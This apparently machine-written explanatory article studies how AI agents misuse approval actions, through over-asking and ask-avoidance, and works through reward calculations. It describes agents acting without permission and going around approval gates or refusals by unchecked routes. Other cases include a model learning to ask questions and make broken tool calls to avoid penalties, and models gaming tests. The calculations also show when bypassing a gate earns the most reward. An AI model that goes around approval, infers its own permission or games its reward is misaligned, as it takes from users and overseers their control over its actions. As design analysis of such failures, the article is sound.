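# Over-asking and ask-avoidance in agents that can request approval

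## What approval actions are and the two ways agents misuse them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or placing orders, and uses each result to choose the next action. Some of these actions cause irreversible harm, so developers give many agents an approval action, which lets them ask for permission before acting. The person or program that answers is the approver. Agents misuse the approval action in two ways. Over-asking means asking when the answer could not reasonably change what the agent should do. Ask-avoidance means not asking when an action needs approval. The agent instead guesses, acts without permission, or achieves the same effect by a route that bypasses approval.

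Much of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks many times and a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The agent's policy is how likely it is to take each available action, given everything it has seen so far. Training shifts the policy toward actions that preceded high rewards. The training environment consists of the tasks, the tools, the scoring program and whatever replies to the agent.

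That environment is almost never the real world. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on this kind of training, says that an agent with real side effects must train on a sandboxed (sealed-off) copy of the system, because exploration includes actions nobody anticipated. Its schedule adds human confirmation only in production. Practice at scale also takes more trial conversations than people could sit through, so developers use simulated users, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains. Similarly, a simulated approver is a program that answers the agent's requests for permission during training.

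A gate blocks certain actions until an approver allows them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which deny rules block some actions outright, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and a person decides the rest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant in which the policy proposes an action, a separate verifier estimates the risk, and only uncertain cases go to a human. Some gates request approval automatically whenever the agent attempts a covered action, while other systems leave it to the agent to ask. Anyone counting requests needs to know which kind of system produced them, because forty prompts in an afternoon may come from a strict gate even if the model never chose to ask.

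### Permission requests and clarification questions

An agent requests permission when it needs authority to act, and asks a clarification question when it lacks information about what the user wants. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios for testing when agents check with their users, illustrates the difference with files. An agent needs clarification if it doesn't know which of two identically named reports the user means. It may need permission to permanently delete a file even when it knows everything relevant.

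*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the separation into an agent's records. Each value the agent relies on carries one mark for whether it is current and another for whether the user has authorised it. A fare quote of $120 can be current but unauthorised because the user set a cap of $100. The agent has nothing left to find out; the user has to raise the cap. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) formalises the separation. Let *b* be the agent's belief about the situation and *κ* its ledger of permissions. When the agent asks question *q* and receives answer *y*, the belief becomes *b*<sup>q,y</sup>, but the ledger changes only if *y* contains a verified grant of permission.

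An approver that can only answer yes or no will serve permission requests well but leave many clarification questions unanswered. Pochampally gave the same plain approval to the question that ended each of 227 test episodes. The agent then took the action after 117 of the 120 questions that only asked for permission, but after just 33.3% of questions about timing and 75.0% of those that mixed permission with a request for information. People can also find the distinction hard to draw. Pochampally's three annotators agreed moderately on whether an agent should act at all (0.543, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less well when they also had to say which kind of check was needed (0.437).

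Most controlled training studies, meaning those that train an agent under a known reward and measure how its asking changes, are about clarification questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards agents for when and what they ask in ambiguous conversations. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains small models on question-answering tasks with a simulated user who knows the hidden intent. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, trained a larger model to ask about gaps in coding and database tasks, where every gap is missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. Rewarding an agent for noticing missing information may or may not teach it to wait for approval, so readers need to know which kind of question a study measured before applying its results here. There is less evidence on behavior closer to asking permission, but *Not Every User Says It All*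 (2026), which covers tool-using agents trained with simulated users, reports agents acting without confirmation after training.

### Tidying a repository

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to tidy a repository, the folder that holds a software project. The agent finds ten files that look like clutter. Eight are build outputs, which one command can recreate in a minute. The other two hold results from an old experiment, were there before the agent started, and have no other copy. The project's rules let the agent delete anything it can regenerate but require approval to delete anything that can't be restored. Real products have similar rules. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, lists irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session among the actions the agent's automatic reviewer blocks by default.

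Two facts, whether a deletion needs approval and whether the agent asks, give four cases:

| | The agent asks | The agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval needed** (two result files) | Good asking | Ask-avoidance, here by silent guessing |
| **Approval not needed** (eight build outputs) | Over-asking | Correct independent action |

An over-asking agent sends ten requests, one for each file. Eight of them have only one sensible answer, and the user has to read them all to find the two that matter. Trinh and colleagues point out that using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

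An agent that asks well deletes the eight build outputs, then sends a single request in which it names the two result files and states that no copy exists, and waits for an answer. The request needs this detail because an approval should cover only what the approver saw. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, spending a $500 nonrefundable certificate on a $348 fare requires the user's explicit approval of the $152 loss. By the same reasoning, a yes to "May I finish cleaning up?" does not cover deleting the only copy of somebody's data.

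An agent that avoids asking might decide that an experiment looks abandoned, delete the results and report that it has tidied the repository. Its guess may be right. Trinh and colleagues observe that benchmarks that score only the finished work give an agent the same score for a lucky guess as for asking.

So far the approval rule has been only a written instruction. If a gate enforces it, a fifth behaviour becomes possible, in which the agent goes around the gate. After the gate stops the deletion, or the approver refuses it, the agent gets rid of the two files by a route the gate does not cover. The gate checks particular actions, but the user cares about their effect, so the agent can go around the gate whenever an unchecked action has the same effect.

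An agent can keep working after a block without circumventing it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which audits how agents behave around write-protected files, counts several responses as legitimate: working out why the block exists, drafting the change elsewhere with a clear label, and naming the block and waiting. The agent circumvents the block if its new route reaches the effect that the gate or the approver refused. A bare "no" can leave unclear which effects are refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. In the repository, "no" might mean that the results must stay, or only that the user would prefer to archive them. An agent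 that cannot tell should leave the two files alone, finish the rest, report which files remain and why, and let the user choose.

### Why both patterns are degenerate

A degenerate policy is a learned way of acting that scores well by applying one habit to every case instead of judging each one. Suppose an agent asks for approval with probability *p*₁ when an action needs it and *p*₀ when the action does not. Good judgement puts *p*₁ near 1 and *p*₀ near 0. Both are near 1 for an agent that asks about everything and near 0 for one that never asks. Either way, the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is close to zero, and the user learns nothing about the action from whether the agent asks. Bypassing the approval gate is a form of never asking, since the agent tries to get past every gate regardless of what the approver would have said.

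An agent that always acts or always asks can score surprisingly well. On DelegationBench, always acting matches the annotators' majority label in 46.3% of scenarios, and always asking for permission matches it in 47.7%. Pochampally tested ten language models, which scored from 50.6% to 73.4%, so the weakest beat always asking by only about three points. In the repository example, the agent that makes ten requests gets full marks if the scorer counts only lost data, and the agent that deletes all ten files gets full marks if it counts only cleared files.

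Agents can learn such habits quickly in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes preliminary runs with a cooperative simulated user, who revealed the next part of a hidden goal whenever the agent vaguely invited more detail. The agent soon settled into repeating vague questions, which earned high rewards in training but failed on harder tasks. That study concerned requests for clarification. For requests for permission, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe an opposite pressure in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), writing about OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They say that optimising an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome".

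### How commercial agents ask for permission

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. The proposals mostly try to spare users from constant questions. Twelve reduce the work of stating a policy, twelve enforce policies deterministically, eleven ground them in formal methods, and none fully does all three. Only three of the proposed systems have the user judge each action as it comes up, while four of the five commercial agents did so at least some of the time.

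Michael and Roesner found that these products tend toward one of two extremes, either prompting users frequently or relying on an automatic reviewer that users can barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that had a permission setting, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such settings and freely took actions that required permission in chat mode, such as opening Gmail. The model could therefore reach the user's mail without approval and without misbehaving. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt.

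*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a wider review, discusses 15 production systems that pause for a person's approval, most of which ask about single commands or calls. The simplest let the user only allow or deny the action, while some let the user edit it first. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, requires approval only for some actions. Reading needs no approval, nor do edits inside the user's own project, but submitting a computing job always does in its approval mode.

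In Codex, the sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, and a separate approval policy sets when it must stop and ask before crossing that limit, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Sandbox*. The approver may be the user or a second agent. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the second arrangement with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewing agent, which denied seven. Codex continued by a safer path after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

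Since the survey's tests, Claude Code has moved in the same direction. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start with a classifier reviewing actions in place of the user, citing figures that include a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return. In many agents, a program now reviews actions first, and a person reviews them only after problems occur.

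### Reading a pattern back to its cause

An agent's failure to ask is weak evidence that its training rewarded silence, because asking rates can change greatly without retraining. Pochampally put the same 48 decisions to each model in five equivalent formats, and the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied across formats by between 4.2 percentage points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 52.5 (GPT-OSS-20B). Every model also stopped to ask less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when using tools. The three models that Pochampally gave an explicit written rule followed it almost perfectly, so an agent that seems to have a bad habit may just lack an instruction.

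Product settings can also make a model look reluctant to ask. Claude Code's auto mode prompts the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, and another mode blocks its question tool. In those sessions, the setting may account for most of the apparent reluctance.

Training can also instil behaviour that it doesn't select for. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why language models game their tasks, describes an experiment on programming problems. The experimenters collected solutions from a model that was allowed to write code fitted to faulty tests, removed every solution that did so, and trained a model on the rest. That model still gamed tests at far above the baseline rate. The experiment was about test-gaming, but the same caution applies to asking, because a trained model can have habits that training never scored as a success. Showing that a reward causes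 over-asking or ask-avoidance requires changing the reward while keeping the model, the prompts and the gate the same.

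## Calculating what a reward pays for asking, acting and going around

Anyone who wants to show that a reward causes over-asking or ask-avoidance first needs to predict which choice that reward favours. They can do this by comparing the average reward of each choice open to the agent, using a few quantities and simple algebra. The comparison gives the direction in which training pushes the agent, but how far the agent moves also depends on the learning algorithm and on how often the agent tries each choice.

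The calculation shows which actions a reward encourages, not which ones the agent is authorised to take. A small chance of harm does not entitle an agent to act, so *Proactive Service Agents* treats authorisation as a limit on which actions the agent may consider, rather than as one more drawback to weigh. A reward can encourage actions that the rules forbid, and the formulas are meant to identify when it does.

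### Acting or asking

Take a single action. Let *p* be the chance, given everything the agent can see, that the user does not want it. If the user does want it, performing it earns *V*. If not, the scoring program subtracts a penalty *L*, but only with probability *d*, because some harm escapes its checks. The average reward for acting without asking is

acting = (1 − *p*)*V* − *pdL*

Now suppose the agent can ask a perfect approver, who approves every wanted action and refuses every unwanted one. Each request costs *c*, whatever the answer. After a yes the agent performs the action and earns *V*. After a no it does nothing and earns nothing. So

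asking = (1 − *p*)*V* − *c*

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves *pdL* − *c*. Asking therefore pays better than acting when

*p* > *c*/(*dL*)

*V* drops out because the agent receives it on every wanted action whether or not it asks. A perfect approver only protects the agent from the expected penalty, so the agent should ask when the reward it gives up by asking is less than *pdL*.

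Let *V* = 1, *L* = 5 and *d* = 0.8, so *dL* = 4. If the penalty for asking is 0.02, the agent does best to ask whenever the chance that the action is unwanted exceeds 0.5%. Few actions in real work are that safe, so the agent does best to ask about almost everything. A penalty of 0.5 raises the threshold to 12.5%. A penalty of 5 raises it to 125%, which no probability can reach, so the agent does best never to ask.

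An agent that never asks can still drop an action and earn zero. Acting earns less than zero once *p* exceeds *V*/(*V* + *dL*), here 20%. If the penalty for asking is 5, the highest-reward policy therefore acts when *p* is below 20% and silently drops the action otherwise. Because the agent can drop actions, asking is useful only if its penalty, *c*, is well below 4. At *c* = 0.8 and *p* = 20%, acting, asking and doing nothing all earn zero. At any higher *c*, asking is never the best option, whatever the value of *p*.

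The probability *p* depends on what the agent knows as much as on the action. Pathak and Krishna (2026) make this point in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, about robots that have just failed at a task and must either act on their own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. A robot that interprets its sensor data badly should ask even when the data contain the answer. An agent that cannot tell cases apart develops blanket habits, as the ten files in the repository illustrate. Suppose the user would refuse to have the two result files deleted but wants the eight build outputs gone. If the agent cannot tell the files apart, *p* is 20% for each of them. That is above the threshold at both *c* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.5, so the agent asks ten times either way.

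An agent that can tell the two result files from the other eight still needs a reason to ask only about those two. Asking about all ten files earns 8 − 10*c*, where *c* is the penalty for each request, and asking only about the two result files earns 8 − 2*c*. At *c* = 0.02 the totals are 7.80 and 7.96, a gain of about 2% from asking selectively. At *c* = 0.5 they are 3 and 7. When the penalty is low, over-asking therefore loses almost no reward, and random variation between training attempts can easily swamp the difference.

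A single cut-off is also a simplification. *Proactive Service Agents* derives one only for a one-step choice among options ranked in advance. In a longer task, waiting has value because the agent may learn something that answers its question before it has to ask.

### Approvers who make mistakes

Suppose the approver wrongly refuses a share *f* of the actions the user wants. Asking now earns (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*V* − *c*, and the threshold becomes

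*p* > (*c* + *fV*)/(*dL* + *fV*)

| Asking cost | Threshold with a perfect approver | Threshold if the approver refuses 20% of wanted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| 5 | never ask | never ask |

At *c* = 0.02, mistaken refusals raise the threshold far more than the deduction for asking does. The threshold would still be 4.8% with no deduction. It also depends on *V* again, because an agent that is mistakenly refused loses a reward it could have had by acting. If a designer raises *V* from 1 to 10 to encourage finished work, the threshold at *c* = 0.02 rises from 5.2% to about 34%. A bigger reward for completion therefore discourages asking if the approver is imperfect, although it would not affect the choice with a perfect approver.

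Approvers also err by saying yes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), study participants approved 40% to 67% of the permission prompts for actions that went beyond what the task required, depending on the permission system. If *g* is the share of unwanted actions that the approver lets through, and the scorer still penalises those actions, *dL* in the threshold becomes (1 − *g*)*dL*. With *g* = 0.4, no mistaken refusals and a deduction of 0.5 for asking, the threshold rises from 12.5% to 20.8%. If the scorer instead excuses any harm the approver allowed, the threshold stays at 12.5%, because asking then protects the agent from the penalty however careless the approver is.

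Pathak and Krishna work through a case with several kinds of error. Their simulated person names the true cause of the robot's failure 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. A repair carries a penalty of 1, plus 10 if it is wrong. If the penalty for a question is 3, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. A robot that is right 40% of the time has an expected penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks; for one that is right 80% of the time, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8. The cut-off rises to 82% if the question penalty is 1 and falls to 24% if it is 6. At 10, the robot should never ask. These are predictions for a robot that maximises reward, and the models the researchers tested did not respond to a fourfold change in the question penalty.

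When *g* reaches 1, the approver says yes to everything, and the agent loses *c* by asking and gains nothing. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how this can happen with an attentive approver. In its example, a warehouse robot has found that a shelf bracket will give way under a fast grasp, but it does not know whether the operator cares more about safety or speed. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the accident would be a loss of 840 to a safety-minded operator, so asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator is safety-minded exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. This is the threshold *c*/(*dL*) when punishment is certain.

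The operator, however, cannot see the bracket. She estimates a 30% chance of a hazard, which gives the grasp an expected value of 49 to her, so she would approve it. If she learns nothing new from the request, she approves, the load falls, and the robot has gained nothing by asking. If she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she takes the request as a warning and stops the grasp. An agent that asks about everything removes this signal, so approvers fall back on their prior beliefs, which favour approval when most actions are harmless.

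### Adding a way around the gate

The economics of law enforcement supplies the next piece. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, studied offenders who can spend effort on reducing the chance that the authorities catch and fine them. Because that effort is itself costly, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. An agent facing a gate may have a similar option. Going around takes effort worth *k* in extra steps and failed attempts. The scorer detects it with probability *m* and then subtracts a penalty *B*. Any harm draws the ordinary penalty *L* with a lower probability *d*′, because a route that escapes the gate often escapes the scorer's checks for harm as well. So

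going around = (1 − *p*)*V* − *k* − *mB* − *pd*′*L*

With a perfect approver, every choice except dropping the action yields (1 − *p*)*V* minus a deduction. The deduction is *pdL* for acting openly, where nothing physically prevents it, *c* for asking, and *k* + *mB* + *pd*′*L* for going around.

Let *k* = 0.05, *m* = 0.1, *B* = 1 and *d*′ = 0.1, and take a gated action with *p* = 20%. The penalty for going around is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25, and the penalty for acting openly is 0.80. If the penalty for asking is above 0.25, going around earns the highest reward. A designer who raises the asking penalty that far to stop an agent pestering its user therefore gives the agent an incentive to bypass the user.

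The asking cost can also be too low. Take an ungated action with *p* = 2%, which the designer wants the agent to perform without asking. Acting carries an expected penalty of 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, so the agent does better by asking whenever the asking cost is below 0.08. The usable range for *c* therefore runs from 0.08 to 0.25. Both of the moderate-looking values used earlier fall outside this range, since the agent gains from needless requests at 0.02 and from going around at 0.5.

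*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) set the penalty for asking on the same principle, so that neither always asking nor never asking earned the most reward, but its agent had no way to bypass the approval step. If the agent in the worked example couldn't bypass approval either, the penalty for asking could rise to 0.8.

A real environment has many actions, and the same penalty for asking usually has to apply to all of them. The riskiest action that the agent should perform without asking sets the lower limit on that penalty. The gated action with the smallest penalty for going around the gate sets the upper limit. For gated actions that the user would nearly always accept, *p* is close to zero, and the penalty for going around the gate is only *k* + *mB*, or 0.15. Several ordinary changes narrow the range between the limits further or eliminate it.

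| Change to the worked example | *c* must be above | *c* must be below | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Penalty for detected going around rises to *B* = 3 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.45 |
| Scorer never detects going around (*m* = 0) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.15 |
| Scorer detects neither the route nor the harm (*m* = 0, *d*′ = 0) | 0.08 | 0.05 | empty |
| Riskiest ungated action has *p* = 7% | 0.28 | 0.25 | empty |
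| Approver refuses 20% of wanted actions | 0 | 0.09 | 0 to 0.09 |
| Approver refuses 35% of wanted actions | 0 | −0.03 | empty |

When the range is empty, any penalty for asking produces at least one of the two failures. The designer has to change something else, such as how well the scorer detects the route or which actions require approval.

In the approver's rows, mistaken refusals lower the expected reward from asking by (1 − *p*)*fV*, which is 0.16 for the gated action when *f* = 20%. This reduces the upper limit on the asking cost from 0.25 to 0.09. Once the approver refuses more than about 31% of wanted actions, going around earns more reward than asking, even with an asking cost of zero. The lower limit disappears because mistaken refusals already deter the agent from asking about the 2% action.

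Raising the general penalty for harm is a poor way to stop agents going around, for roughly the reason Malik gives. Doubling *L* to 10 raises the expected loss from acting openly on the gated action from 0.80 to 1.60, but raises the expected loss from going around only from 0.25 to 0.35. Most of the extra penalty falls on agents that act where the scorer can see them. Doubling *L* also makes needless requests more attractive, since the lower limit for *c* doubles to 0.16.

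### After a refusal

Once the approver has said no, the agent has already lost *c* and can either stop and report or look for another route. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests and watched the agent carry on with a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

Let *S* be the reward for stopping and reporting. Suppose the scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task, so that it pays *V* however the agent got there, and suppose it penalises nothing except detected going around. Then

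going around after a refusal = *V* − *k* − *mB*

With the same numbers, this is 0.95 − *m*. If stopping scores 0, as it does under any scorer that rewards only finished tasks, going around scores higher than stopping unless the scorer detects it at least 95% of the time. If stopping scores 0.5, that threshold falls to 45%. A designer who cannot improve detection could raise the penalty *B* instead. At *m* = 0.1, *B* would have to exceed 9.5 when *S* = 0, and 4.5 when *S* = 0.5.

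Tests of factual knowledge have a similar problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a test which scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer makes guessing the best policy at any level of confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a 1-point penalty for wrong answers makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a 9-point penalty only above 90%. An agent that stops after a refusal is likewise declining to answer, and a scorer that gives no credit for stopping marks it the same as a failed attempt.

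Rewarding a proper stop also improves the agent's earlier choice of whether to ask. A refusal is now worth *S* instead of nothing, so asking earns an extra *pS*. With *S* = 0.5, the upper limit for the asking penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.35, while the lower limit rises only from 0.08 to 0.09. The reward has to depend on a genuine refusal. If the agent could collect 0.5 merely by declaring itself blocked, it would earn more by abandoning any ungated action with *p* above 10%, since acting would earn less than 0.5.

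A scorer that tracked what the user wanted would remove much of the incentive to go around refusals. A perfect approver refuses only unwanted actions, and if the scorer gives no reward for those, going around a refusal always leaves the agent worse off. The incentive therefore exists only when the scorer and approver disagree, and mistaken refusals are enough to make them disagree. Suppose the approver refuses every unwanted action and 20% of wanted ones. For an action with *p* = 20%, it refuses 20 unwanted cases and 16 wanted cases in every hundred, so 44% of refusals are mistakes. Going around a refusal then earns 0.44*V* on average, or a net gain of about 0.02 after subtracting effort, detection and the occasional penalty for harm.

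For an action with *p* = 2%, the same approver's refusals are mistaken 91% of the time, and going around earns about 0.71. An approver that often refuses harmless requests is therefore more dangerous in training than one that is too strict about risky requests, because the agent learns that refusals usually block legitimate rewards.

### What the asking cost should represent

So far *c* has been a number that the designer picks, and designers have interpreted it in different ways. *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), an early use of reinforcement learning to teach a program when to ask, penalized each question and described the penalty as a reflection of the teacher's patience. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025), the designer decides how many requests for help people can handle, then looks for the penalty per request that keeps the trained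 agent within that limit. The limit determines *c*, so the designer doesn't have to estimate how bad an interruption is.

A cap on requests can replace the penalty for asking. *Learning to Trust* (2025) describes both methods. Under the cap, the agent sees a counter that falls with each request until it can no longer ask. A capped agent still has a reason to hold back, because a request now may use up one that would be more valuable later. With a cap of two, an agent that can tell the ten files apart would save both requests for the experimental results. The same cap does harm in a task with three actions that need approval, because the agent can't ask about all of them.

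*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026; not the group behind *Authorization Closure Graph*) breaks the cost into parts. In its model, several agents work for one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, and in each period it can search existing records for that information, do work that does not depend on it, or send the person a question. The person is available in any period with probability *a* and answers at most one question at a time. Sending a question incurs a notification fee, and the person's reply incurs an answering fee. Each unfinished task also adds a delay weight *w* to the cost every period, and *w* is higher for urgent work.

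A person who is available with probability *a* takes 1/*a* periods on average to respond, so an agent with nothing else to do loses *w*/*a* by waiting. If two agents are stuck and only the person can help, sharing that person adds min(*w*₁, *w*₂)/*a* to their total loss, because the less urgent agent has to wait for a second opening. Wang and colleagues call this the pairwise price of shared attention. With weights of 4 and 1 and a person available half the time, this price is 2.

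Suppose, in the units of the worked example, that a notification lowers the reward by 0.02 and an answer lowers it by 0.03. Each of two stuck agents has a delay weight of 0.02, and the approver is available half the time. The penalties for waiting and for using shared attention are then 0.04 each, so the total penalty for asking is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.13, inside the usable range. If the approver is available only a tenth of the time, those two penalties rise to 0.20 each and the total becomes 0.45. The penalty for going around is 0.25, so going around now gives a higher reward than asking, even though neither the gate nor the agent has changed. A designer can create this incentive without writing any penalty for asking into the reward. If training gives higher rewards to faster finishes, or cuts attempts off at a time limit, a slow approver makes asking less rewarding.

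The model also gives two thresholds for how long an agent should search before it gives up. Consider an agent that has finished its other work. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer, so the chance *q* that the next search succeeds keeps falling. Before the agent has asked, a successful search saves the notification fee, the answering fee and the wait. After it has asked, the notification fee is gone, and a search can save only the answering fee and the wait. While the person is away, the agent should therefore keep searching only as long as

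*q* × (answering fee + *w*/*a*) > cost of one search

In one example, the answering fee and the delay weight are both 1, the person is available half the time, and each search carries a penalty of 0.1. There is a 60% chance that the records hold the answer, and if they do, each search finds it half the time. An agent with a question already waiting should stop searching after five failures, whatever the notification fee was. When an agent should send the question depends heavily on that fee. It should ask at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. At a fee of 60, the agent should therefore tolerate one more failed search before asking than an agent with a waiting question should before stopping.

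Having other work to do can make it better to ask earlier. Suppose the notification fee is 1, one search is enough to settle whether the records hold the answer, and there is an even chance that they do. An agent with no other work should search first. If it also has one unit of work that does not depend on the answer, it should ask immediately and work while it waits. This raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it gives the highest expected reward. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of over-asking. An agent tidying the repository might reasonably send its question about the result files at the start and clear the build outputs in the meantime, which avoids most of the delay that asking would otherwise cause.

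Agents that share a person ask too much when they ignore one another. Wang and colleagues compared their coordinated policy with one in which each agent acted as if it had the person to itself. Across 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the uncoordinated agents used an average of 2.67 answers per group, against 2.55 under the best possible policy. Coordination saved 2.3% of total cost with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. In a small trial, language-model agents made purchasing decisions. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the uncoordinated agents asked about all four of their tasks and never searched. The coordinated agents asked three questions on average and cost 11% less, though the trial had only ten groups of tasks and the saving varied widely.

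These results concern clarification questions, and the agents in the model never act on a guess or bypass anything. The reward accounting applies to permission requests better than the search thresholds do, because searching can only find permission that somebody has already granted, such as a standing rule that covers the action. A high notification fee that leads one agent to search the records further may lead another, if it has the option, to bypass the approval step.

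Wang and colleagues also assume that every answer is correct, so they leave out how requests affect the approver's judgement. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to 20%. A guard scored 125 deliberately difficult actions by a coding agent and sent those above a chosen risk level to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent every action to the reviewer, and 42% got through when it sent 64% of all actions. Turan presents this result as a consequence of the assumed fatigue, and nobody has yet fitted the curve to real reviewers.

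Observational evidence suggests that people give up reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some did to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, prompts showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files. Such prompts take up the approver's attention and give them little chance of catching a mistake.

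Turan's curve gives a rough estimate of the damage from an extra request. Suppose the reviewer is already past capacity and 20 more requests are coming, one in ten of which concerns an unwanted action that would do harm worth 5. One extra request lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points on each of them, so it adds 0.02 × 20 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.2 in expected harm. That is ten times the asking penalty of 0.02 and close to the upper limit of 0.25, before counting the reviewer's time or the agent's wait. A penalty that reflected the full burden of a request could therefore exceed the limit, and the agent would then do better by going around the gate. In that case the designer should keep the training penalty below the limit and reduce the reviewer's burden in other ways, such as gating fewer actions or combining several requests into one.

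## Reward and environment features that lead to asking about everything

An agent earns more reward by asking about everything when, even for the safest actions in training, asking reduces its reward by less than the penalty it avoids. A designer can unintentionally create this condition through the penalties, the reward for asking, the approver, the scorer or the choice of tasks.

### Heavy penalties with free asking

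When asking carries no penalty, the threshold *c*/(*dL*) drops to zero. With a perfect approver, asking is then at least as good as acting for every action, and a larger penalty for harm increases its advantage. The same holds for clarification questions. In the reward used by *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), asking beats answering whenever a question raises expected accuracy by more than the penalty for asking, so without a penalty any gain in expected accuracy is enough. A reward that shrinks with every step can limit asking. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) relies on such discounting to keep an agent from asking questions indefinitely.

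The closest evidence from a real product comes from Composer, Cursor's coding model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training the model on live users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The team says that a quirk in the reward meant this incentive never reversed, and that editing rates fall steeply if nobody intervenes. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

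Composer had learned another way to avoid penalties. The team originally discarded training examples that contained invalid tool calls, so these examples were never penalized, and the model learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail a task.

This is good evidence that a production reward can teach a model to ask instead of act. It is weaker evidence about heavy penalties, since the team gives neither the reward formula nor a comparison run, and the model's questions were about what users wanted rather than what they allowed. In a training log, over-asking appears as a rising request rate and a falling rate of consequential actions, with penalties shrinking while completed work does not increase. Splitting requests by the risk of the action makes this pattern easier to see, because an over-asking agent's request rate rises for safe actions too.

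### A bonus for each request

Designers have a reason to reward requests early in training, because an agent that never asks gives the learning algorithm no examples of asking to reinforce. The bonus in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* depends on how much the user's reply helps, so it provides no signal in an attempt without a question. A flat bonus for each request solves this problem crudely. If the bonus exceeds the penalty for asking, the agent gains reward from every request, including requests about actions the user clearly wants, and it can collect the bonus again by repeating a request.

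A small bonus can greatly change how often a model takes an action. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer biomedical questions without searching in 98% of its samples. After the researchers added a bonus of 0.1 for searching, the search rate rose to 96.6%. The bonus came in the middle of a series of fixes, but such a large change is hard to attribute to anything else. However, the experiment did not involve an approver, and searching does not interrupt anyone as a request for approval does.

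Tying the bonus to the content of the reply helps only if the simulated user reveals nothing until asked a specific, relevant question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes an agent that had this kind of bonus and learned to repeat vague questions. The researchers then trained with such a user. In one of their examples, asking a customer to confirm an exchange scored −0.05, while asking for the missing payment method scored 0.65.

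The same example shows why such a bonus works badly for permission requests. The customer's "yes" added nothing to the description of the goal, so the confirmation scored below zero, even though a plain yes may be what an agent needs before it acts.

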